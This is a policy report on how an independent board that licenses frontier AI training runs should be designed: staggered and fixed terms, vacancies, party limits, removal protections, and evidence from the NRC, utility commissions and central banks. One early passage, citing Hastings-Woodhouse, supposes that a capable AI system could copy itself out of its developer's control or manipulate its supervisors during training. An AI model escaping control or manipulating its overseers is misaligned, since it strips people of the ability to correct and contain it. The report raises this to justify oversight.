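# Designing the board of an independent regulator for frontier AI training: terms, vacancies and party balance

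## What a licensing board for AI training would do, and who has proposed one

A licensing board for frontier AI training would be a public body whose members vote on whether a developer may train one of the most powerful AI models. The US federal government has no such body. Senators, scholars and policy researchers have proposed versions of one since 2023, and in September 2026 a bill was introduced in Congress that would require developers to get the government's permission before they build such models. That bill and most of its rivals would give the decision to a single official rather than a board.

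A board needs rules that a single official does not. The law must set how long members serve, in what order their terms end, how many may belong to one party, who may dismiss them, and what happens to pending business while a seat is empty. These rules determine whose appointees hold the majority in a given year and whether the board can lawfully make decisions. Nobody has yet run such a board for AI, so the evidence on these rules comes from older regulators, mainly the American commissions that oversee fields such as nuclear power, broadcasting and elections.

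### What a training licence would cover

Frontier AI training is the computation that produces the most capable AI models. A model begins as a very large set of numbers, called weights, which at first encode nothing useful. In pre-training, thousands of specialised chips process a large body of text and other data and adjust the weights in small steps so that the model predicts the data better. In post-training, the developer tunes the model for particular work and adds safety features. The whole computation is called a training run, and for a frontier model it can take months.

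Lawmakers usually decide which training runs to cover by the number of arithmetic operations they use. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, imposed reporting duties on runs above 10²⁶ operations. The main bill now in Congress sets its threshold at 10²⁵, a tenth of that.

A training licence is official permission that a developer needs to start or continue a covered run. Many proposals instead require permission later, when the model is released. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026), a bill, defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party. A rule that applies only at deployment in that sense doesn't cover training or the developer's internal use of the finished model. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) explains in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that this gap matters because thieves could steal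 the weights of a model that only its developer uses, and a sufficiently capable system might copy itself out of the company's control or manipulate its supervisors before training ends.

Her paper also gives the fullest account of a board's day-to-day work. It concerns a US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans in every cognitive area. Her board therefore supervises one builder rather than the several competing companies a licensing regulator would face, but the decisions are much the same.

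The board's basic task is to approve training runs. Hastings-Woodhouse would have the technical team present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe in a particular setting. Without a convincing one, the project would stop where it is. The team would do this before pre-training, after it, before any internal use, and each time the model is to get access to more systems, data or computing power. That is at least four votes per model. If five companies each trained two covered models a year, the board would vote about forty times a year, and if it could not meet for three months, about ten decisions would be delayed.

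A board can attach conditions to its approval. It might permit a new model only for safety research, or require a new report each time the computing power used for a training run grows by a set factor.

It must also be able to order a pause. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, any member of the technical staff could halt a run at once through a designated contact, and the President could order a halt too. A written justification would go to the internal compliance and risk monitoring teams within the hour, and the board would be told of any credible threat within several more hours. Restarting a dangerous run may be irreversible, so the team would need a new safety case, which she suggests the board should approve by a supermajority. Simple majorities would do for reversible matters such as changes to reporting requirements.

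She concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. If she is right, the board would regularly vote on whether to resume training, and those votes would probably be its most contested.

### Proposals for a board or an independent body

The idea entered Congress in 2023, when Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a short framework for an AI law. According to the Office of Senator Blumenthal, companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would register with an independent oversight body. The body could audit applicants, and licences would depend on programmes for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and incident reporting. Its personnel would be subject to strong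 conflict-of-interest rules, which the senators justified by the danger of capture and of a revolving door between regulator and industry. The senators did not specify how many people would head the body, who would appoint them or how long they would serve.

California came closer to creating a board by statute. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for the open-source community, the AI industry and specialists in fields such as AI safety and cybersecurity. The board would have approved state regulations on the largest models but not licensed individual training runs. But in September 2026 Newsom signed an executive order to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

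Hastings-Woodhouse drew on two nuclear bodies for the make-up of her board. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons facilities. It has up to five members, whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms, and no more than three may come from the same party. Under the 1988 law that created the board, members must be "respected experts in the field of nuclear safety", and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people for the President to consider. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has five commissioners appointed in much the same way, but its statute does not specify what qualifications they need.

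The two bodies differ more in power than in membership. The Department of Energy must give the safety board access to its sites and respond to its recommendations, but it may reject them, whereas the NRC's decisions are binding. Hastings-Woodhouse wants an act of Congress to combine the safety board's expertise with the NRC's authority, and wants the new board confined as far as possible to technical safety. Others would decide how to use AI against a rival state or what to offer China after a pause. She admits that the line is blurry, since worry about falling behind a rival can influence a judgement about how much risk is tolerable.

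*The AI Regulatory Commission*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026), makes the most direct case for a commission that regulates private developers. It would have a chair and several members, and Sunstein considers five a good number. The commission would investigate, demand regular reports from companies, make rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Sunstein says it "might" also have authority over licensing, but marks the point as unclear. He would like the commission to be independent of the President, to reduce political pressure, but thinks Congress probably no longer has the constitutional power to make it so after *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court's 2026 decision on independent agencies. As a fallback, he suggests that a president might publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause. No court could enforce the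 promise. Sunstein calls all of these ideas preliminary and tentative.

Draft legislation from the Office of Senator Warner (2026), apparently for an AI safety board, would give seats to representatives of stakeholder categories. The members elect the chair, who may serve only a single two-year term. When a member leaves, the chair nominates a replacement, from the same category where practicable, and a majority of the board approves the choice. Under this process, neither the President nor the Senate could keep a seat empty by failing to act, but the board would choose its own new members and be less closely tied to elected officials.

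### Proposals that leave the decision to one official or a court

The bill closest to a training licence, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would not create a voting board. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. It would permanently outlaw systems that exceed human abilities across most fields or could disempower humanity. For other advanced AI, it would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports that companies would need a federal charter to build these other systems, would have to open their staff and facilities to regulators, and could lose the charter for violations. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that they would also file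 plans before development and obtain final approval before release. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could still order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it after release.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, as summarized by its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, would give the power to one secretary and limit the board to offering independent scientific and technical advice. The secretary would also adjust the 10²⁵-operation threshold each year.

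According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, one clause would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a covered system until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. The length of the pause would therefore depend on staffing, even without a board. A president who disliked the pause would have a reason to fill posts quickly, while one who liked it could prolong it by leaving them empty.

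The FRONTIER Act is a House bill of 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its number, H.R. 9925, and lists Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, as its sponsor and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, among its cosponsors. The bill would license the independent verification organisations that assess AI developers, not the developers themselves. The June discussion draft gave this licensing power to the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's in-house group for testing AI, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The bill as introduced gives it to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

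This bill does not require advance permission for training. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development only if the company's actions present an imminent catastrophic risk. Because developers would work closely with their auditors, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on whether the auditors remain independent of the industry. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* traces this provision to lessons from finance.

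Anthropic, a leading developer, has lobbied for a bill that would have a judge decide whether to halt a model's release. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, which draws on reporting by Politico, an independent evaluator who sees a danger of a bioweapon, a major cyberattack or loss of control over a model would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. The department would then take its evidence to the federal district court in Washington for a decision. The danger would have to involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and no other federal agency could order a halt. Unlike a licensing system, which requires developers to prove their case before release, the bill would allow a release unless the government proved its case against it.

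Senate negotiators explored a similar mixture. In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and giving federal courts a role if the government wanted to block a release, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

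Even Hawley and Blumenthal, who proposed the 2023 framework, have moved towards a single official. Their later bill, in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would have the Secretary of Energy set up a programme to test advanced systems. The text on Congress.wiki forbids developers who do not comply from deploying their systems, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of October 2026 also relies on existing institutions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write the safety standards, and independent auditors would check compliance before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

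The November 2026 elections made the stricter bills more likely to pass but did not guarantee it. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Cantwell may return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, which has the Sanders bill. The House version is with the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the old Congress ends in early January 2027, but Sanders intends to reintroduce his, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. In *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, Wilkins (2026) says the bill is gaining momentum but doubts whether moderate Democrats will support it.

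The FRONTIER Act faces the same deadline. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, and that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a December floor vote on a combined package. Any licensing bill would also have to get past President Trump, whose Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a federal training licence before 2029 looks unlikely unless he changes his mind.

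### A board or a single head

Sunstein argues that having several members brings more deliberation and more perspectives to the top of an agency. This argument has some force for AI training, where the evidence in a safety case is new and experts disagree widely about the risk. A member who doubts the evidence can make colleagues answer the doubt before they vote, and can publish a dissent if they don't. An adviser to a secretary can't be sure of doing either. A board is also harder to sway through one person, because a developer with billions of dollars invested in a run, or a White House that wants the run to go ahead, has to win over three of five members.

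This protection depends on how hard it is to remove the members, though. If a president can dismiss all five, winning over one person, the president, may again be enough.

Supporters of a single head argue that one person can act faster and is easier to hold responsible. A board must assemble a quorum and win a majority before it can issue an order that a secretary could sign at any hour. If a training run goes wrong, the public knows which secretary approved it, but five commissioners can blame each other or a compromise that none of them fully supported.

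Speed is less of a worry for emergencies than for ordinary approvals, because a law can let one person stop a training run but allow only the board to restart it. The NRC already works roughly this way. Under a 1980 reorganisation plan that followed the accident at Three Mile Island, its chair alone exercises the commission's powers in an emergency at a licensed plant. Delaying an ordinary approval can be expensive, since a developer's chips may stand idle while its application is pending.

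Critics of licensing commissions usually cite the NRC, which they accuse of drastically slowing the growth of nuclear power. In an executive order of May 2025, President Trump said that only two of the reactors the NRC had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. He told the agency to decide on new reactors within 18 months. Defenders of the NRC reply that utilities were already cancelling orders in the 1970s, as growth in electricity demand slowed and construction costs rose, and that for decades afterwards hardly anyone applied to build a plant.

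Both sides are partly right about nuclear power, but neither has shown that the number of commissioners affected the outcome. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) delegates much of its legal authority to a staff of nearly 3,000, that licensing boards usually handle individual plants, and that the five commissioners settle disputes and appeals. A single administrator with the same staff and the same standard of proof might have been just as slow. The NRC's history suggests that a law requiring affirmative proof of safety can hold an industry back for a long time, whether one person or a commission grants the licences.

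### The example board

Applying membership rules to one imaginary regulator makes them easier to compare. Its board has five members who serve five-year terms, with one term ending every 30 June. At most three members may belong to the same party. At least three members must take part for a decision to be valid (a quorum), and a majority of those voting decides. Members leave as soon as their terms end, even if the Senate has not confirmed a successor.

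Nearly all of this comes from the NRC's statute, the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The Act sets the number of members, the five-year terms and their yearly rotation, the party limit and the quorum, and it has no provision letting commissioners stay on after their terms expire. The example board's voting rule differs slightly, because the NRC acts by a majority of the members present, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, while the example board does not count abstentions. The Act also allows the President to remove a commissioner for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The example board has no removal rule because the effect of such a clause now depends on the courts.

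This report judges the rules for the board by whether they prevent regulatory capture and preserve continuity. Regulatory capture is a regulator's lasting tendency to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public purpose the law sets for it. A board is captured if it approves weak safety cases year after year because its members came from the applicants or hope to work for them, though a single weak approval may be just a mistake. Continuity is the regulator's ability to keep making decisions, and to keep its policy reasonably stable, while its members change. A board can fail at this by falling below its quorum halfway through a developer's training run, or by reversing licence conditions each time a new majority arrives.

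## Fixed and staggered terms

The example board has five-year terms, one of which ends every 30 June. This design combines two separate choices, to fix the terms and to stagger them. A fixed term ends a member's right to the seat after a set period, and its length affects what the member stands to gain or lose by a decision. Staggered terms end in different years, and the gap between their end dates limits how fast a new president can change the board.

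If all five board terms ended on the same day every five years, the president would appoint the whole board in four of every five presidential terms and no one in the fifth. With staggered terms, the president would appoint four members in each four-year presidential term. Staggering also keeps some experience on the board, since on 1 July of any year the five members would have served roughly zero, one, two, three and four years.

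### Terms that belong to the seat or to the person

When a member leaves before their term ends, the law has to settle how long the replacement serves. At the NRC the term belongs to the seat, so a commissioner who fills a vacancy serves only the rest of the predecessor's five years. The Federal Reserve Board has the same rule. Adriana Kugler resigned as a governor in August 2025, and her term was due to end at the end of January 2026, so Stephen Miran, who took her seat in September, got a term of less than five months.

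At other bodies, each appointee starts a new full term. Sabine Lautenschläger left the Executive Board of the European Central Bank in October 2019, more than two years early, and her successor, Isabel Schnabel, received a full eight years from January 2020. This gives every appointee the same security of tenure, but the end dates drift, and after a few resignations several terms may end close together.

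Giving each new member a fresh term also rewards a well-timed resignation. Suppose a member whose term ends in June 2029 resigns in the autumn of 2028 so that the outgoing president can choose the successor. If the term belongs to the seat, the successor must still leave in June 2029, and the president's choice serves for only about eight months. With a fresh five-year term, the successor stays until the autumn of 2033. The example board therefore needs the NRC's rule that a successor serves only the rest of the term, which also keeps its terms ending one at a time. The rule occasionally produces a very short term, which few good candidates will want unless they expect a longer one to follow.

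### Why long terms might protect members

The argument for long terms is that board members think less about what comes after the board, and more about doing their present job well, when the end of their term is further away. They may want another job, the respect of their profession or a further term, and developers and politicians can influence their chances through job offers, public criticism or a say in reappointment. If these motives determine how members decide, longer terms should make them harder to pressure.

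The economist Clare Leaver formalised the argument. The regulator in her model wants to decide correctly, but she also wants future employers or professional peers to think her able. The firm she regulates knows whether each decision was right. It threatens to publicise her mistakes when she has been tough, but keeps quiet about them when she has been generous. A very able regulator welcomes the scrutiny, but a less able one is sometimes generous against her own evidence because she knows a tough decision may expose her. Leaver calls this "minimal squawk" behaviour, which can arise without bribes or bad intentions.

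The length of the term enters through δ, the weight that the regulator puts on her reputation compared with the satisfaction of a good decision. Leaver assumes that the satisfaction lasts while she is in office and that her reputation counts for ever afterwards. This gives

δ = 1 / ((1 + i)ᵀ⁺¹ − 1),

where T is the length of the term and i is the rate at which the regulator discounts the future. With a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, δ is about 2.9 for a five-year term, 2.1 for seven years and 0.9 for fourteen. Below a certain value of δ the firm's threat stops working and even the less able regulator follows her evidence.

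Theories of regulatory capture led many people to the opposite conclusion, that terms should be short. If firms buy favours, a long term gives a regulator and a firm more time to build trust, and past favours give each of them leverage over the other. A bribe also buys more when the regulator has longer left in office. This reasoning lay behind Italy's decision to limit the term of its central bank governor after a scandal in 2005.

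### Evidence from utility commissions

The two theories make different predictions about state public utility commissions, the boards that regulate what American electricity companies may charge. When a company's costs fall, a commission looking after consumers should open a formal review and lower the company's prices. Commissions whose members serve longer terms will do this more often if Leaver's theory is right, and less often if firms are buying favours.

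Leaver (2009), *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, tested these predictions and rejected the capture theory. The working-paper version, Leaver (2007), covers 99 companies in 39 states between 1982 and 1990. Moving from five-year to six-year terms was associated with a rise of 6.3 percentage points in a company's yearly chance of facing a review. As her model predicts, the rise was 12.4 points for the companies whose operating costs had fallen most, and there was no rise for those whose costs had risen most.

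Five states changed the length of their terms in those years. Pennsylvania made the biggest cut, from ten years to five. The average term in the five states dropped from 6.6 years to 4.8, and the share of companies facing a new review dropped from 64 to 5 per cent. Reviews became rarer everywhere, but the share fell only from 57 to 25 per cent in the states that kept terms of six years or more. Because so few states changed their terms, the margin of error is wide, and the difference between the two groups is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

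Leaver also estimates that an extra year of term saved the average household about $20 a year, which looks too high. She multiplied a price reduction of 0.067 cents per kilowatt-hour by 105 million BTU of electricity per household, or about 30,800 kilowatt-hours, roughly three times what an average American household used. At 10,000 kilowatt-hours, the saving would be about $7. The finding that longer terms went with lower prices does not depend on this calculation.

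Two other explanations could account for the reviews. First, companies may have asked for them in order to raise their prices, and the yearbooks Leaver used do not consistently record who asked. But if company requests explained the result, prices should have been higher where terms were longer, and they were lower. Second, commissioners with longer terms may know the job better. Leaver replies that reviews dropped immediately after states shortened their terms, before the commissioners could have lost any experience, though she thinks learning may still play a part. She also declines to recommend appointment for life, because she cannot rule out from her data that firms would turn to bribery if terms became long enough.

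How far this carries over to AI depends on which mistakes become public. If a board refuses a training run that would have been safe, the developer can point to its idle chips and to a rival's similar model that has done no harm. If the board approves a dangerous run, outsiders may learn nothing for months. As with utilities, this would give members with short terms a reason to be lenient. However, a disaster after an approval would be far more visible than an electricity bill that is slightly too high, and fear of one could make members too strict. In Leaver's model, weaker regulators also lean towards toughness when critics expose only generous mistakes, and the bias disappears when both kinds of mistake come to light. A longer term should reduce either bias, as should publishing the safety cases and the board's reasons.

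### Reappointment and actual tenure

A long term offers less protection if members seldom serve it out or hope for another. Hauge, Jamison and Prieger (2011), in *Oust the Louse*, traced the 1,164 people who sat on state utility commissions between 1970 and 2005. About 22 per cent left before their term expired. Of those eligible for another term, 49 per cent did not serve one. A few states elect their commissioners, so these figures are only a rough guide to a federal board whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms.

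Some of this turnover looks like political punishment. Commissioners were more likely to leave office when their state's electricity prices were high, even after accounting for fuel costs. Prices for industrial customers, who can organise more easily than households, had the larger effect. Commissioners were less likely to get another term if they belonged to a different party than the governor or if an earlier governor had appointed them.

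The records do not show why commissioners left, and some may have taken well-paid jobs in the industry. Hauge and colleagues compared states that restrict such moves with states that do not. If most departures were for industry jobs, commissioners should have stayed longer in the states with restrictions. Their tenure was shorter there, which suggests political reasons for leaving, although the comparison is indirect. Prices also tended to be a little lower after these departures, so the threat of losing a seat seems to have influenced the commissioners who remained.

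A member of the example board who wants a second term would face the most pressure in the fourth and fifth years. By then the member would know which president would decide on reappointment and probably which developers that president favoured. Members are supposed to judge a safety case on its evidence, not on how their vote might affect their reappointment, although voters might welcome this pressure as a form of accountability.

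Congress could forbid reappointment, as it does for Federal Reserve governors who have served a full 14-year term. Politicians could then no longer reward a member with another term, but the member would still need another job afterward. Leaver notes that George Hilton argued in 1972 that regulators who did not expect another term would try to please the firms that might hire them. A 40-year-old machine-learning researcher who leaves the board after five years will probably get the best-paid offers from the companies whose training runs the board approved. A single term of seven or more years would only postpone that problem, so a ban on reappointment works best with limits on later employment.

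Katz and Miran (2024), by contrast, propose reforming the Federal Reserve by shortening its governors' terms and letting the President remove them at will. They argue that greater presidential oversight would give the board more democratic legitimacy. To balance it, they would strengthen the regional Reserve Banks and have state governors choose the banks' directors. A licensing board for AI has no regional banks, so a law that copied only the shorter terms and at-will removal would give the President most of the control with nothing to balance it.

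### Members whose knowledge goes out of date

A stronger objection to long terms is that members' knowledge of AI may go out of date. A commissioner who took office in July 2021 for five years would have started 16 months before the release of ChatGPT and would still have been ruling on training runs in the spring of 2026. In September 2025 Hastings-Woodhouse illustrated the pace of progress with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o3 model had scored 25 per cent on it, up from its predecessor's 2 per cent. A year later Epoch AI, which maintains the test, declared even its hardest tier saturated. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) warns of a mismatch between the pace of government procedure and the pace of AI, and a board whose members serve long terms is among the slowest parts of government to change.

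Rotation partly addresses this worry. With one term ending each year, the newest member should always have left other work within about the past year, and the average member of the example board would have served two and a half years. Seven-year terms on a board of seven would raise that average by only one year. Members would also keep learning, because they would see confidential evidence from every developer that applies, which nobody inside a single company sees. They would lose hands-on experience of building models over time, but a good technical staff can supply much of that.

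The evidence moderately favours a term somewhat longer than five years over a shorter one. Leaver's data come from a slow-moving industry and mostly cover terms of four to eight years, so they cannot show that a ten- or fourteen-year term would suit an AI regulator's board.

### The arithmetic of staggering

If a board has N seats and evenly staggered terms of T years, a term ends every T/N years, and about 4N/T terms end during a four-year presidency. When N is odd, a majority is (N + 1)/2 seats, so a new president needs about T(N + 1)/(2N) years to appoint one. This estimate assumes that the president takes office just after a term has ended. A president who takes office just before a term ends can appoint a majority T/N years sooner.

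| Seats and term | Existing body with this pattern | Terms ending in a four-year presidency | Years until the president has appointed a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seats, 5 years | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 4 | 3 |
| 5 seats, 7 years | Federal Trade Commission | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| 7 seats, 14 years | Federal Reserve Board | 2 | 8 |

On a board of five with five-year terms, a one-term president will have appointed a majority after two to three years and can work with it for a year or more. With seven-year terms, that majority comes only in the last 14 months or so of the presidency, or just after it. At the Federal Reserve, even a president who serves eight years may only just reach a majority if every governor serves a full term.

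Because T appears in both formulas, Congress can't lengthen the terms of a five-member board without also slowing its turnover. It can avoid this by adding seats. A seven-member board with seven-year terms still has one term ending each year, or four in each four-year presidential term, so a new president needs about four years to appoint a majority.

### A new president faces the example board

Party control of the board can change long before a new president has appointed a majority of its members. Suppose the example board has been running for some years when a new president takes office on 20 January 2029. Three of the five members belong to the other party and two to the president's. Terms end on 30 June of 2029, 2030, 2031 and 2032, and for simplicity the Senate confirms each successor immediately.

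The president needs to gain only one seat for a majority. If the first term to end belongs to a member of the opposing party, the president can replace that member with an ally in the summer of 2029, which gives the president's party a 3–2 majority after about five months. If it belongs to a member of the president's own party, the new appointment doesn't change the balance, and the majority may change in June 2030, after about 17 months. At worst, both allies' terms end first. The third term to end must then be an opponent's, and the majority changes in June 2031, after about 29 months.

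The two allies can occupy the five places in the calendar in ten ways. Six of these give the president a majority after five months, three after 17 and one after 29. If all ten were equally likely, the average wait would be about 11 months.

These outcomes are not equally likely, though, when the presidency alternates between the parties. The term that ends in June 2029 would have begun in July 2024, before the previous president took office in January 2025. If the president in July 2024 chose a member of his own party, that member would be an ally of the new president, who would gain nothing by filling the seat. The previous president would have filled the other four seats, three with members of his own party and, because of the party limit, one with a member of the other party. The new president would then have to wait 17 months after taking office to gain a majority, or 29 if the next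 term to end was the remaining ally's. The example board would therefore usually keep its old majority for well over a year.

A change of majority on the board could determine the conditions on a developer's licence halfway through a project. A company that began planning a large run in late 2028 might apply to one majority for permission to start pre-training and to another for permission to use the finished model. The company would at least know in advance from the schedule of terms when the change was due, but it could not rely on that schedule if the president could dismiss members at will.

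### What early departures do to the schedule

The formulas also assume that members stay until their terms end. If 22 per cent of the example board's terms ended early, as at the state utility commissions, the board would have about nine unplanned vacancies over ten four-year presidencies, or nearly one in each. If each member decided independently whether to leave early, the chance that all five sitting members would complete their terms would be about 29 per cent.

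The Federal Reserve's staggered terms give a president about two of the board's seven seats to fill in four years. President Trump in his first term and President Biden in his each appointed four new governors, a majority that would take eight years to appoint on schedule. Most of the difference came from governors leaving early and from seats that were already empty.

Resignations can also disrupt the spacing of terms for years if each replacement gets a fresh term. If the members whose terms run to 2031 and 2032 both resign in the autumn of 2029, the president who took office that January will fill three seats within a year, including the ordinary opening in June, instead of in 29 months. With fresh five-year terms, all three appointees would leave between June and the autumn of 2034, and whoever was president then could replace a majority of the board in a few months. If the two replacements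 instead serve only the rest of their predecessors' terms, the 2029 president still appoints a majority early, but those seats open in 2031 and 2032 as scheduled.

### The first appointments

The president in office when the law takes effect may fill all five seats on a new board. Laws usually give the first members terms of different lengths so that their seats don't all open at once. Under the Energy Reorganization Act, the first five commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission received terms of one, two, three, four and five years, and the president decided who got which term.

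The founding president's advantage lasts a long time. Suppose Congress creates the example board in early 2029 and one of the first terms ends each June from 2030 to 2034. The founding president will refill the first three seats for full terms before leaving in January 2033. The next president will start with five members whom the predecessor chose and cannot replace a majority of them until June 2035.

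A president who assigns the first terms and expects to serve four full years can prolong their party's majority by giving its members the shortest terms. Suppose the party's three members get terms of one, two and three years. The president can renew these seats in 2030, 2031 and 2032, and they then run until 2035, 2036 and 2037. The first two seats to open under a successor from the other party, in 2033 and 2034, are already held by the successor's party, so the successor has to wait 29 months for a majority. If the president's party had taken the three longest first terms, one of its seats would open in June 2033 and the successor would wait only five months.

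Congress could remove this choice by having the members draw lots, as the first US senators did in 1789 to decide whose terms would end first. It could also assign the terms alternately to the two parties. If the first, third and fifth terms went to the president's party, a successor from the other party would wait 17 months.

Very short first terms also weaken the protection a fixed term is supposed to give. In Leaver's formula, with the same 5 per cent discount rate, a one-year term puts a weight of almost 10 on reputation, more than three times the weight for a five-year term. A member with a one-year term would need to think about reappointment or another job almost from the first day, while the board was writing its basic rules. Starting with terms of three to seven years would avoid this and still leave one term ending each year. It would also reduce the number of seats the founding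 president could fill a second time.

### Models and evidence from central banks

Economists have studied staggered boards most closely in central banking, where a change of policy after each election can unsettle the whole economy. Waller (1998), in *Appointing the Median Voter of a Policy Board*, models how two parties fill such a board. He assumes three seats with three-period terms, so one seat opens each period. One party wants policy at 0 and the other at 1. The president nominates members, the Senate confirms them, and the member whose preferred policy is in the middle decides the outcome.

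In the most partisan case, policy without a board jumps to 0 or 1 depending on who wins each election. With a board, the president's party has to find a nominee whom the other party prefers to an empty seat. The other party can refuse to confirm anyone until the board has no members left and the elected government takes over policy again, but it would then risk losing the next election and getting the policy it likes least. The president therefore offers the most partisan candidate the Senate will accept. Over time, these bargains bring policy to the average of what the two parties would have done in office. If each party is equally likely to win elections, policy stays at one half.

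This perfect stability requires four conditions. Terms must be long compared with the time between elections, each party's chance of winning must stay constant, the parties must be indifferent to risk, and different parties must always control the presidency and the Senate. When any of these fails, policy varies again, although less than it would without a board. Longer terms or more seats usually reduce the variation. The published version, *Policy Boards and Policy Smoothing* (Waller, 2000), also finds substantial smoothing compared with a simple model in which elected officials set policy.

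The example board would meet these conditions poorly. Its five-year terms are only slightly longer than a presidential term, and every president since Bill Clinton has had a Senate of his own party for at least part of his time in office. In Waller's model, a president in that position appoints pure partisans. The model leaves out party limits, which would restrain such a president, and resignations, which would give him more seats to fill. It also assumes that nobody can remove a member. If a new president could remove members, he would not need to bargain over one seat at a time.

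There is little direct evidence on staggering, because most studies of real central banks concern a single governor. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026) examined 132 changes of governor in 28 economies since 2000. Inflation was higher and more volatile under governors whose appointments were politically motivated, and people also expected it to be. The appointments may not have caused this, since a government that picks a loyal governor may also be mismanaging the economy in other ways. Still, the finding suggests that control over appointments can matter as much as term length.

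Waller also mentions the economist Lars Svensson's account of the Swedish central bank, whose appointment rules created uncertainty about monetary policy instead of reducing it. A board therefore does not guarantee steady policy. For the example board, Waller's results suggest seven-year terms, seven seats or both, so that a single election would have less effect on the conditions of a training licence.

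## Removal of members before their terms end

For-cause protection lets the president dismiss a member only for reasons listed in the law, usually inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance (serious wrongdoing in office). Voting to refuse a licence to a developer the president favours is not one of these reasons, so the president would have to wait for that member's term to end. Without this protection, the president could dismiss the member at any point in a five-year term.

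On the example board, the power to dismiss members at will can matter more than the order in which terms end. If everyone serves a full term, a new president with two allies on the board must wait between 5 and 29 months for a majority, but a president with this power could get one on the first day by dismissing two opponents. The two allies could then outvote the one remaining opponent, and the three members would be just enough for a quorum.

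A member who expects a new president to dismiss her within a year votes under roughly the same incentives as a member with a one-year term in Leaver's model. A president who can dismiss members one at a time can also punish a member for a single vote, which is a more direct pressure that the model leaves out.

### From Myers to Trump v. Slaughter

The US Constitution explains how the president appoints senior officers, but it mentions their removal only in connection with impeachment. The Supreme Court has been filling this gap for a century. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), it considered whether President Wilson could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate consent that an 1876 law required. Chief Justice Taft, a former president, wrote that a president must be able to remove executive officers for whom he can no longer be responsible.

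Nine years later, the Court limited that principle in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. President Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), two years into a seven-year term without citing any of the reasons for removal listed in the statute. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his back pay. The Court ruled unanimously for the estate because it considered the FTC's work mainly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative" rather than executive. Congress later created many more commissions whose members had the same protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* describes how courts at first applied the ruling broadly and later narrowed it.

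Much of the narrowing concerned agencies with one head. In *Seila Law* (2020), the Court struck down the removal protection of the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) it did the same for the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency. Both rulings left the protections of commission members in place. Chief Justice Roberts suggested in 2020 that Congress could fix the consumer bureau's legal problem by giving it several members. For the next six years, a regulator headed by a board could therefore claim a legal independence unavailable to one with a single head.

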